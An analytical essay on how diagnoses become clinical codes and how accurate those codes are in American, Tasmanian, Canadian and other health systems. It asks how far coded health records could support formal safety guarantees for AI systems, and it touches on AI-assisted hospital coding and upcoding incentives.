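# Coded health records as inputs to AI systems with safety guarantees

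## How a diagnosis becomes a code, and what a safety guarantee needs from it

A clinical code is an entry from a fixed list that stands for a detail about a patient or a service, such as a disease, an operation, a drug or an allergy. A doctor may write "chest infection, prob. pneumonia" in the notes, and the hospital's bill will list J18.9, the code for pneumonia with no organism named. Hospitals, insurers and governments rely on codes because software can count, compare and price them without interpreting a sentence.

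Codes also interest researchers who want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety. A proof works on defined symbols, but much of what AI systems take in from the world, such as camera images and speech, arrives as raw signal. The contents of a coded health record reach the software already in symbols (symbolic input, for short). People choose those symbols under payment rules, time pressure and local habit, so how far a proof could rely on a code depends on how people chose it.

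### The code systems

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as a way to count deaths. *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traces it to a list of 179 causes of death that the French physician Jacques Bertillon introduced in 1893. Each revision added codes, which led people to use the ICD for hospital statistics, research, quality measurement and, from October 1983, payments to American hospitals by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The United States records diagnoses with ICD-10-CM, an expanded version of the World Health Organization's tenth revision, ICD-10. The 2027 edition of ICD-10-CM has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

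ICD-10-CM describes what is wrong with a patient. American hospitals and doctors use other code sets to record what clinicians do about it. ICD-10-PCS classifies inpatient procedures, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released*. Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association maintains, covers doctors' services and outpatient procedures, such as office visits and knee operations.

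SNOMED CT is a terminology for the care record, with finer distinctions than billing requires and many synonyms that lead to the same concept. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* (Gabel, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes electronic records in which a doctor searches SNOMED CT for a disease and the software stores the associated ICD code. The billing office therefore receives an entry from a statistical classification that someone else has matched to the doctor's clinical term.

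### One patient, from symptom to claim

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman on Medicare comes to an American emergency department with a cough, a fever and some confusion. O'Malley and colleagues divide what happens next into a "patient trajectory", her progress through the hospital, and a "paper trail", the growth of her record. They find that errors can arise along both.

The trajectory starts when the patient describes her symptoms. She mentions the cough but not the month of poor appetite before it, and the doctor, who has a full waiting room, does not ask, so the poor appetite will not be coded. The doctor then orders tests, and the result depends on which tests the doctor thinks of, which ones the hospital has and how well they distinguish between diseases. Her chest X-ray shows a hazy patch that could be pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart. The doctor thinks pneumonia is more likely,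 admits her and starts antibiotics.

That judgement is already an inference about the state of the lungs. O'Malley and colleagues define a diagnosis as a word label for the disease that a clinician presumes is causing the symptoms, and they add that hardly any diagnosis is certain, even at autopsy. They give the example of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain. Its symptoms have many other possible causes, and when they wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm that one had occurred. In studies they cite, clinicians agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time, and even perfect transcription by a coder would not remove that disagreement.

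The doctor then writes the note. Doctors often have five to ten names for the same condition, and the choice of name can decide the code. One doctor may record a stroke as an "intracerebral haemorrhage" and another as a "cerebrovascular accident". Both are technically right, but under the ninth revision of the ICD they led to different codes, 431 and 436. Doctors also leave things out. In a 1985 study of 1,829 Veterans Administration records, omissions made up over 40% of physicians' errors. The invented patient has a blood sodium of 131, a little below normal. Her doctor restricts her fluids but never mentions the sodium in the discharge summary.

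After she goes home, a coder assigns codes from her file. Federal law requires the coder to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The coder first identifies the principal diagnosis, the condition found "after study" to be chiefly responsible for the admission. The discharge summary lists "probable pneumonia". For an inpatient, the coder must treat a probable condition as established, so J18.9 goes on the claim without the word "probable". If the doctor had instead sent her home from the emergency department with the same words in the notes, the outpatient rule would have forbidden J18.9, and the coder would have recorded the cough and the fever. If an inpatient's doctor cannot decide between pneumonia and heart failure and writes "either/or",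 the coder enters both as though they were confirmed.

The low sodium (hyponatraemia) is handled differently. On a hospital stay, coders may not code an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider (the clinician legally accountable for the diagnosis) indicates that it matters clinically. Because the doctor treated the low sodium, the coder may send a query asking whether to add it. It therefore reaches the claim, as code E87.1, only if the coder pursues the query and the doctor confirms that the result matters clinically.

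Suppose the doctor also wrote "acute respiratory failure" because the patient needed oxygen on the first night, but the coder doubts she was ever that ill. The coder should still assign the code. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, the provider's statement that a patient has a condition is sufficient, and the clinical criteria behind that statement play no part in the choice of code. A coder should query a record that contradicts itself, but may not re-diagnose the patient. This is probably the most important rule for anyone who hopes to infer patients' conditions from their codes, because a correctly assigned code shows only that an authorised person stated a condition.

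The rule also makes it harder to detect coding errors automatically. Gabel and colleagues applied hand-written rules to laboratory results, nursing charts and drug orders from a year of admissions at the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles. In about a third of admissions, they found evidence of a disease with no matching code. But their rule for hyponatraemia counted any sodium result of 134 or below, and the official guidelines don't allow a code based on a laboratory value alone. Some of the apparent omissions are therefore codes that a careful coder would have left out, though it is hard to know how many.

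Coders also make plain mistakes. O'Malley and colleagues cite a test in which 11 experienced coders, who knew someone would check their work, went through 471 records and differed in at least one data field on more than half of them. A coder may choose a vague code where the chart supports a precise one, or list respiratory failure ahead of the heart failure that caused it. To bill sooner, some hospitals have coders start before discharge, when the last results are still missing. Another source of error is upcoding, which means recording a more severe or better-paid code than the patient's condition supports. At the time of the study, recoding a urinary tract infection as septicaemia added over $2,000 to a payment. In the process O'Malley and colleagues describe, a physician finally attests that the codes are accurate, often in a hurry and from memory.

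A program called a grouper then assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment category that depends on the coded diagnoses and procedures. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, from an association of healthcare finance managers, lists 768 groups for the current year. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* has three for simple pneumonia: 193 with a major complication or comorbidity, 194 with only an ordinary one, and 195 with neither. Hyponatraemia counts as ordinary and respiratory failure as major. The same woman's stay therefore belongs in DRG 195 if her claim lists pneumonia alone, in 194 if the doctor adds hyponatraemia in answer to the query about her sodium, and in 193 if the summary includes the words "acute respiratory failure".

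Each DRG has a relative weight, which Medicare multiplies by a standard rate. For fiscal 2027, HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) gives this rate as about $6,849 for operating costs plus $540 for capital, before local adjustments, so a difference of 0.1 in weight changes the payment by roughly $739. The hospital's actual costs hardly affect the payment, because Medicare adds an outlier payment only when costs exceed the normal payment by more than $49,346. The hospital therefore has a good financial reason to ask the doctor about the sodium, but not about a detail that leaves the DRG unchanged. A hospital's documentation practice consists of such incentives and the habits, rules and software that shape what clinicians and coders enter.

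### Codes that clinicians enter themselves

Coders assign the codes on a hospital claim after discharge, but clinicians enter many other codes during care. They record allergies, pick a diagnosis at the end of an emergency visit, and keep the problem list, a running inventory of a patient's conditions. Gabel and colleagues point out that electronic records often require an ICD diagnosis before a clinician can order a procedure, a drug or a laboratory test, so clinicians enter some of these codes because they need to place an order.

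Entries made by clinicians and by coders tend to fail in different ways. A clinician has seen the patient but may have only a few seconds to find a code in a search box, and may know little about coding rules. Coders know the rules and have the complete file, but they can only code what others wrote in it. An emergency diagnosis records what someone believed early on, perhaps before the decisive test came back. A problem-list entry can remain for years after the problem has ended if nobody removes it, and an allergy entry often relies on the patient's account of something that happened long ago.

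Timing also determines which codes an AI system can use. Software that advises a doctor during a hospital stay has to use what clinicians have entered so far, because the coder's version does not exist yet. Software that works for an insurer mostly receives the coder's version. An accuracy figure for one of these sources does not apply to the other.

### Measuring whether a code is right

Researchers test codes against a reference standard, the source they agree to treat as the truth. This is usually an expert's reading of the full chart. For example, they might look for a pneumonia code in the records of 1,000 patients and have a physician review every chart.

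| | Physician finds pneumonia | Physician finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Code absent | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whose record contains the code, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whose record lacks the code, here 880 of 900, or 97.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of coded patients who have the condition, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Negative predictive value is the share of uncoded patients who do not have the condition, here 880 of 920, or 95.7%.

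The code and the physician agree on 940 patients out of 1,000, which sounds excellent, but most patients have no pneumonia and two careless reviewers could agree on most of them by luck. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Chance agreement is calculated from the totals in the table. The code is present for 8% of patients and the physician finds pneumonia in 10%, so unrelated judgements would both be positive in 0.08 × 0.10 of cases and both be negative in 0.92 × 0.90, a total of 0.836. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the transient ischaemic attack, the studies that O'Malley and colleagues cite found a kappa of just above 0.40 between clinicians.

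Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the code finds 6 of them and wrongly marks about 22 others, so the positive predictive value drops from 75% to about 21%. A hospital therefore cannot use the positive predictive value from another hospital with a different mix of patients, even if its coders are just as good. Sensitivity also varies widely in practice. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies, in which the middle half of sensitivities ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%.

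All these numbers depend on the reference standard. For influenza, the standard can be a laboratory test, and *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* compares codes with viral tests. For most conditions, the only available standard is the patient's chart. O'Malley and colleagues make clear that a chart review measures how well coders agree with physicians who read the same documents, not whether the diagnosis in those documents was correct. If heart failure caused the haze on the invented patient's X-ray, her pneumonia code could still pass the review.

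### What a safety guarantee consists of

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees "guaranteed safe AI". They criticize current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They want a guarantee closer to what engineers demand of bridges and aircraft, and they build it from three components.

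The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Both are relative to the world model, so if that model is wrong, the system may do harm even if the proof has no errors.

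Without a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that a program never returns a negative dose. People usually care about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and linking an output to an outcome requires some account of what happens in between. The world model only has to cover what is relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give medical diagnosis as one example of what such a system might one day do.

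### The trouble with perception

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a rule that a self-driving car must stop at least ten feet short of any pedestrian. The rule fits in one sentence, but it covers how the car detects a pedestrian in a sensor signal, what the car decides to do, and how it carries out the decision, each of which has its own semantics. Engineers may be able to verify each part separately and still find it hard to combine the results into a claim about the whole car.

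Sensor inputs are the hardest to specify. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and people seem to learn such categories partly from examples, so developers train the software on examples too. But a set of examples can't replace a specification, which covers every possible case. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods in the main automotive safety standard cannot be used without a specification.

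*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying vision systems, states the problem mathematically. A colour image is a grid of numbers between 0 and 255. Any such grid counts as an image, but very few show anything recognisable, and nobody can specify which ones do. Anyone who could extract the number and position of pedestrians from the grid without error would already have solved the problem that a car's vision software is meant to solve. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, starts from the same difficulty and calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

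There are ways around this, but they have drawbacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stating safety for the vehicle as a whole and leaving the detector unspecified. *CAMUS* brings a simulator into the proof. Whoever sets up a simulated street decides where the pedestrians are, so "pedestrian" has an exact definition. The proof then applies to pedestrians as the simulator draws them, and someone still has to argue that real ones are similar enough.

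### The appeal of symbols, and the catch

A prescribing system might have a rule that it must never order a drug that is dangerous in advanced kidney disease for a patient whose record contains N18.5, the code for stage 5 chronic kidney disease. A programmer can write the check for that code in one line, and a verifier can show that the system obeys the rule on every possible record.

Coded records have an advantage over images because a computer can check directly whether a record contains N18.5, whereas nobody knows how to write "shows a pedestrian" as a property of the pixels. The advantage has little to do with size, since the sets of possible records and possible images are both astronomically large. The DRG grouper already uses this property of codes. One could prove that every claim with a given pneumonia code as principal diagnosis and a given set of complications is assigned to DRG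 193, and the proof would leave nothing out because the payment rules define DRGs in terms of codes.

The kidney rule, "No patient whose record contains N18.5 gets the drug", covers only the system's input and output. To guarantee that no patient with stage 5 kidney disease gets the drug, the world model must also connect the code to the patient's kidneys. Part of this connection depends on coding conventions, which are easy to miss, but a formaliser who reads the manual closely can write them into the model permanently. In an ICD-10-CM title, for example, "and" can mean "or", so the code for tuberculosis of bones and joints also covers tuberculosis of a bone alone. Where the index links two conditions by "with", coders must assume that one caused the other unless the documentation or another guideline rules it out.

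The rest of the connection depends on the people who handle the record, and no manual determines what they will do. A designer could assume that the codes are correct, but this gives only a conditional guarantee, which holds only if the stated assumptions about the record are true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how quickly such a guarantee can weaken. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that a verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each decision is a step and the relevant code is wrong 1% of the time, which would be very good by the standards of real records, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37% after a hundred decisions. The true probability should be higher because many wrong codes would do no harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

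Alternatively, the designer could build human behaviour into the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of things they might do, and requiring the system to be safe for every member of the set. Applied to records, this means the system must be safe under any record the patient's true condition could have produced. Since doctors sometimes fail to record kidney disease, a missing N18.5 could never justify ordering the drug, and the system would have to ask for a kidney test first. That may be good medicine, but the system would then be relying on the test instead of the code.

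The official guidelines define the pneumonia code J18.9 exactly, in terms of what a provider wrote and in what setting, roughly as the simulator defines the pedestrian. A proof about coded pneumonia is therefore a proof about pneumonia as the guidelines define it. A code has exact syntax, but the question is whether it also has a meaning that a proof can rely on, and for which decisions.

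## Emergency department codes in Tasmania checked against the notes

Staff in the four public emergency departments of Tasmania, an Australian state of about 577,000 people, must enter a diagnosis code before they discharge a patient. Doctors, nurses, nurse practitioners and physiotherapists can enter it, even for a patient they have never treated, and the system does not record who entered it. They choose the code from a list that a statewide working group adapted from ICD-10-AM, the Australian version of ICD-10.

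Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, checked 300 of these codes against the notes, using the first 300 visits between noon and 6 p.m. in the first week of January 2024. Day and evening staff both work in those hours, so the sample was likely to include codes from many clinicians, some fresh and some tired. However, the illnesses people bring and how staff code them may differ between summer afternoons and winter nights.

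A specialist emergency physician and a research fellow with a nursing background each graded every code without seeing the other's grades. Their five levels cover whether a code is right and whether it could be used later for audit, research or planning. The last column shows the results for the 208 codes that both reviewers graded the same.

| Level | Meaning | Counts as | Codes (of 208) |
|---|---|---|---|
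| 1 | The most appropriate code | Usable | 139 (66.8%) |
| 2 | Acceptable, and specific enough for later use | Usable | 14 (6.7%) |
| 3 | Acceptable, but too general for later use | Unusable | 33 (15.9%) |
| 4 | Inappropriate code | Unusable | 9 (4.3%) |
| 5 | Too little documentation to judge | Unusable | 13 (6.3%) |

If the notes described a broken wrist, the code for that fracture would be level 1. A code for an unspecified wrist injury would be true but wouldn't help someone counting fractures, so it would be level 3. A code for a sprained ankle would be level 4.

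Of the 208 codes, 153 (73.6%) were usable. The share was 63.6% (49 of 77) at the first hospital, 77.8% (49 of 63) at the second, 75.6% (31 of 41) at the third and 88.9% (24 of 27) at the fourth. With numbers this small, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty even if all four hospitals coded equally well. If the differences are real, the reason is unknown. Tran and colleagues point out that the first hospital sees at least twice as many patients a year as any of the others, but the others depend more on temporary staff, which one might expect to make their coding worse.

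### The 92 disputed codes

The reviewers chose the same level for 69.3% of the 300 codes, with a kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. On the simpler question of whether a code was usable, they agreed on 245 codes, or 81.7%, with a kappa of 0.58. (The first kappa is a little odd, since the same paper gives values between 0.65 and 0.71 for each hospital separately, and combining the hospitals would not normally produce a lower one. The percentages are easier to rely on.)

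Tran and colleagues left the 92 disputed codes out of the accuracy figures rather than ask a third person to settle them, reasoning that uncertainty about the diagnosis and the choice of code is a normal part of emergency work. The published accuracy therefore describes only the records on which the two expert reviewers agreed. The 139 codes that both reviewers considered the best choice make up 66.8% of the agreed cases but only 46.3% of the full sample.

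The error rate is even more sensitive to this choice. The physician marked 36 of the 300 codes as incorrect (12%), and the research fellow marked 12 (4%). They agreed on 9, so the rate is 3% if both reviewers must mark a code as incorrect and 13% if either one is enough. The published 4.3% comes from dividing those 9 codes by 208.

The reviewers disagreed less often about usability than about level. In 37 of the 92 disputes, they chose different levels but agreed on whether the code was usable. In the other 55, one would have used the code and the other would not. A kappa of 0.58 implies a chance agreement of about 56%, which is consistent with each reviewer calling roughly 68% of the 300 codes usable. The published figure of 73.6% is a little higher.

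Both reviewers could see the code that the clinician had chosen. Tran and colleagues had a good reason for this, because nobody can judge whether a code is usable without seeing it. But accepting a reasonable code is easier than choosing the same one independently, so the reviewers would probably have matched the clinicians less often if they had coded the visits from scratch. For example, a reviewer who sees "gastroenteritis" and finds vomiting in the notes may accept the code, though from the notes alone she might have chosen "nausea and vomiting". The reviewers also judged only the main diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure how often staff failed to record a patient's other conditions.

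### When more than one code is right

Of the two reviewers, the research fellow put 73 codes in level 3 (acceptable but too general), and the physician put only 42 there. Tran and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' jobs may explain the difference. The research fellow uses such data for audits and knows how little one can do with a vague code, while the physician has no special training in audit or research. If so, the two could read a record the same way and still grade its code differently because they had different uses in mind.

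Some codes are vague because the doctor did not know more. Under guidance from AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, clinicians base the emergency diagnosis on what they know at the end of the stay. If a man comes in with chest pain and the tests find no cause, "chest pain" is the accurate code, but it would still count as level 3 in the Tasmanian scheme. Symptoms, signs and abnormal test results are the largest group of emergency diagnoses in Australia, accounting for 27% of all visits in 2024–25. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 86% of emergency clinicians said that more than one code could be appropriate, and 76% had never been formally introduced to the coding system.

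Some of the apparent coding errors in Tasmania are therefore cases with no single right code. Better training could reduce clear mistakes, such as recording a sprained ankle as a broken wrist, but it can't settle which code to use when two fit.

In *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes* (Hartka, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), three physicians were given 90 written diagnoses from Scottish emergency departments and asked for the best ICD-10 code for each. They only had to translate a short phrase, without examining a patient or interpreting a chart, so the study comes close to isolating the problem of choosing a code. A fourth reviewer settled their disagreements. Each physician matched the final answer for 93–96% of diagnoses on the first character of the code, which roughly indicates the area of medicine, but for only 76–79% on the full code. These figures are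 somewhat generous, because the physicians' own choices helped determine the final answer. Software that uses only the broad category, such as respiratory disease, should therefore get better data than software that uses the exact code.

Professional coders do better. For *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, Peng, Eastwood and colleagues had auditors recode 1,636 visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada, where trained coders assign the codes. Coder and auditor agreed on the main diagnosis in 86.5% of cases at three characters and 82.2% at four. Four-character agreement ranged from 57.9% to 93.4% across departments, so large differences between hospitals also occur outside Tasmania and when trained coders, rather than clinicians, enter the codes.

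Peng and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by type. In 23.6% of them, coder and auditor had chosen different codes for the same condition, for example "chest pain, unspecified" and "other chest pain". In another 20.9%, the conditions were similar, and often one code was just more specific than the other. In 16.5%, the conditions were completely different. Even for pneumonia (J18), the auditors agreed with only 15 of the hospital coders' 20 uses of the code.

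Tran and colleagues cite these Alberta results as accuracy figures of 82.2–86.5% and compare them with their own 66.8%. But the Alberta results measure agreement between two readers of the same chart, which Peng and colleagues warn does not establish validity. They mention a separate study in which the code for low blood sodium had a specificity above 99% but a sensitivity of 7.5%. Two coders could agree almost perfectly on which charts lacked the code, and most patients with low sodium would still go uncounted.

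The Tasmanian result compares least favourably with one from New Zealand. Jones, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of real-time SNOMED-CT coding by clinicians*, studied a large city emergency department where clinicians record diagnoses in SNOMED CT during the visit. Tran and colleagues report that the clinicians' entries agreed with those of blinded auditors in 97.4% of cases, which they find unsurprising because the designers of SNOMED CT wanted a more intuitive way for clinicians to record what they mean.

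That may be part of the explanation, and blinding makes the result more impressive because the auditors could not be swayed by the original entry. But the definition of agreement may matter as much. Excluding the 13 undocumented Tasmanian cases and counting any acceptable code as agreement, however general, gives 186 of 195, or 95.4%. A lenient definition in New Zealand and a strict one in Tasmania could produce much of the gap between 97.4% and 66.8%, even if the clinicians were equally careful.

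### Too little time to find the code

Some errors occur simply because finding and entering the right codes takes time and effort. For *Primary healthcare professionals' approach to clinical coding*, Davies, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 doctors, pharmacists and administrators in Welsh general practice. One doctor uses the right code if it appears within three clicks, and otherwise takes the nearest one that seems to fit. Another has ten minutes per patient, spends seven or eight of them on the medical problem, and has no time left to search for a code. A third finds it easier to list everything under one code when a patient brings three or four problems.

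The free text then holds the information that the code lacks. An administrator described entries coded "had a chat to patient" where someone had typed in a diagnosis of stage four prostate cancer. The next doctor can read that note, but a program that reads only the codes would miss the cancer.

Haste can also put a disease in the record that nobody has diagnosed. A mother telephoned an out-of-hours service and said that her son was behaving oddly, like an aunt who had schizophrenia. A clerk picked out the last word and coded the son as having schizophrenia. His doctor noticed the error only during a medical assessment for the driving licence agency, because the man was taking no medication for the condition. Accounts from nineteen volunteers can't establish how often this happens, but they show how a formally valid code can enter a record without a diagnosis.

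Hospital coders depend on notes that other people wrote in a hurry. Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, surveyed 162 coders in Portugal, where only physicians code hospital records. Of these, 58% disagreed that clinicians have enough time to write in adequate detail. Two thirds reported frequent copying and pasting, which can carry an old error forward through a record, and about half often met unexplained acronyms. Only about 11% of invited coders responded, and dissatisfied coders may have been more likely to do so. Still, 78% of respondents thought the codes good enough for hospital funding, and 75% for research.

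Coders are also short of time. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* describes coders who work to quotas and can't spend long rechecking a disorganised chart. Payment gives hospitals reasons to favour certain codes, whereas coders who lack time seem mostly to choose vaguer codes or leave codes out.

### Results from 280 other studies

Few other figures are directly comparable with Tasmania's. Only 6 of the 280 studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed used emergency department records, and the review excluded symptom codes. However, it shows how widely coding accuracy varies across the rest of medicine.

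In the middle half of the studies, sensitivity ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, specificity from 90.0% to 99.6%, and positive predictive value from 59.4% to 91.1%. The codes therefore missed more than half of the patients who had the condition in a quarter of the studies that measured sensitivity. Specificity is much higher, but it is easier to achieve because most people do not have any given disease and nobody records it for them. Still, at a specificity of 90.0%, most entries for a rare disease are false.

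Campbell and colleagues declined to calculate a pooled average. Pooling makes sense when studies estimate roughly the same quantity, and these did not. Some validated codes for cancer, others for infections. The codes came from hospital records, insurance claims or registries, and were checked against charts, laboratory tests or patients' own reports. Sensitivities for cancers were mostly high, with the middle half between 70.4% and 99.9%, while those for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases ranged from 18.4% to 93.6%. Sensitivity can vary nearly as much for a single disease. An earlier review that Campbell and colleagues cite found sensitivities for heart attack between 36% and 94%, which differed according to whether researchers counted "possible" cases or only "definite" ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a code therefore needs a study of that code, preferably from a similar hospital.

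Such studies usually treat the chart as the truth, as 53.6% of the 280 did, although the Tasmanian reviewers show how differently two people can judge the same notes. Campbell and colleagues also rated the risk of bias from the reference standard as high in 44.6% of the studies, after considering whether researchers had defined the standard adequately and in what order they had assessed the code and the standard. A low sensitivity may therefore mean that coders missed real cases or that chart reviewers counted too many.

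### The same hospitals over two decades

Accuracy also changes with time. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities*, compared codes with charts for 17 conditions at four Alberta hospitals. They used 4,008 patients from 2003, 3,045 from 2015 and 9,024 from a third group, labelled 2022 but covering discharges from 2017 to mid-2022. Experienced nurses read the charts under a fixed protocol and agreed well with each other, with kappas above 0.80 for all 17 conditions in the first two groups and above 0.72 for 15 in the third. Their task was easier than the Tasmanian reviewers' because they only had to decide whether the patient had a condition.

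The table gives the percentage of patients with each of four conditions, according to the charts and then according to the codes.

| Condition | 2003: chart / code | 2015: chart / code | 2022: chart / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.6 / 12.7 | 19.2 / 17.1 | 18.9 / 17.8 |
| Hypertension | 30.2 / 22.3 | 48.5 / 26.5 | 44.4 / 14.5 |
| Kidney disease | 4.0 / 5.0 | 14.2 / 2.9 | 13.9 / 2.1 |
| Peptic ulcer disease | 2.5 / 1.3 | 32.4 / 0.9 | 19.1 / 1.2 |

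By 2022, the nurses found hypertension in 44.4% of patients, but coders recorded it for only 14.5%. Fifteen of the 17 conditions were less common in the codes than in the charts, or very nearly so, in every period, and sensitivity tended to fall for all of them except diabetes. Pan and colleagues think the main reasons are rising patient numbers and the limited time coders have for each chart, though they did not measure workload.

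Diabetes coding remained reliable because Canadian standards require coders to record diabetes whenever it appears in the notes. Coders need to record most other conditions only if they meet certain criteria, such as prolonging the stay. A coder who leaves out well-controlled hypertension may be following the rules, and the missing code is an error only for someone who wants a full list of the patient's diseases. But an unchanged rule would not explain why hypertension coding got worse.

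The peptic ulcer figures cast doubt on the charts as well. In the charts, ulcers went from 2.5% of inpatients to 32.4% in twelve years and then fell to 19.1%, which is hard to believe, especially as the codes barely changed. Pan and colleagues mention a slight change of definition between 2015 and 2022, but that can't account for the earlier rise. Measured against the 2015 charts, the ulcer code has a sensitivity of about 1.3%, probably more because of what the nurses counted as ulcer disease than because of how the coders worked.

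Software can recover some missing conditions from earlier hospital stays. When Pan and colleagues added five previous years of codes to the 2022 group, recorded hypertension rose from 14.5% to 26.6%. But the older codes also brought back past health problems, and heart failure, diabetes, paralysis and metastatic cancer became more common in the codes than in the charts.

The gaps hardly matter for some purposes. Pan and colleagues used the 17 conditions to predict which patients would die in hospital. They evaluated the predictions with the C-statistic, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. In 2022 the C-statistic was 0.783 using the codes and 0.808 using the charts. A prediction that combines many conditions across thousands of patients can still work well with many entries missing, but a rule that withholds a drug because of one code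 won't withhold it if that code is absent.

In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, Januel, Luthi and colleagues (2011) followed three Swiss hospitals from 1999 to 2003, after the introduction of ICD-10, and found that the coding of patients' additional conditions became more accurate. Whether coding becomes more or less accurate depends on the place and the period, so a hospital has to keep measuring its accuracy.

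Old measurements of a code's accuracy can become misleading, as they did for kidney disease in Alberta. The share of coded patients who really had kidney disease rose from 63.7% in 2003 to 96.3% in 2022, but the code's sensitivity, the share of kidney patients who were coded, fell from about 80% to about 15% (calculated from the published percentages). The later notes may have mentioned milder disease that coders were not required to record. Whatever the reason, software that treated a missing kidney code as a sign of healthy kidneys would have missed about one in five kidney patients in 2003 and about six in seven in 2022.

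## Anaemia after childbirth and AI-assisted hospital coding

Emergency staff in Tasmania and coders in Alberta left codes vague or missing partly because they had no time to look for better ones. Many American hospitals now use software that scans a patient's whole chart in seconds and suggests diagnoses that nobody has coded. The hospital often earns more when it accepts a suggestion. The best-documented dispute about this software concerns the use of code D62 for women who have just given birth. The code stands for acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after sudden blood loss.

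### How one diagnosis changes the payment

A hypothetical woman has a caesarean section that goes well. Overnight her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, falls from 12.0 to 9.6 grams per decilitre. A nurse repeats the blood count in the morning, and the woman goes home on the planned day. If her claim lists no complication, the grouper assigns the stay to DRG 788. If the doctor writes "acute blood loss anaemia", the coder adds D62, which counts as a complication or comorbidity (CC), and the stay moves up a tier to DRG 787. A major complication or comorbidity (MCC) would move it to DRG 786.

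Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that her insurer pays $12,000 multiplied by the DRG's weight, and that the weights are 0.9 for DRG 788 and 1.1 for DRG 787. The hospital receives $10,800 without D62 and $13,200 with it, a difference of $2,400. If the hospital handles 2,000 such births a year and the share with D62 rises from 4.0% to 12.3%, another 166 women get the code and the hospital collects up to $398,400 more. The increase is smaller if some of those women's claims already list another CC, because they are in DRG 787 anyway.

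The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, states in its public summary *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* that each secondary diagnosis lets the hospital bill more. Cheryl Ericson, a nurse who specialises in hospital documentation, replies in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that only about a quarter of diagnosis codes count as a CC or MCC. She is right, but D62 is one of them, so her correction doesn't help hospitals in the anaemia case.

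Ericson also says that a coder may report a secondary diagnosis only if the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay, or extra nursing care or monitoring. In the example, only the second blood count could meet this requirement, and whether it does depends on whether the hospital repeats the count for everyone. Ericson would not ask a doctor about anaemia because of routine daily counts. Other specialists might, and the $2,400 at stake would give them an incentive to ask.

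### Coding and prices before AI

Economists found hospitals responding to such incentives long before AI coding tools were available. In 1988 Medicare stopped using patients' age to choose between paired payment groups, which sharply changed the price of 43% of its admissions. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) found that hospitals responded mainly by shifting patients into the codes whose price had risen most, and that for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. Dafny found little sign that the hospitals treated those patients more intensively.

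Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share of these patients in the highest-paying billing group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted from non-profit to for-profit. A change of owner seems unlikely to have made patients' pneumonia more severe, so the larger rise at converted hospitals probably reflects a change in coding.

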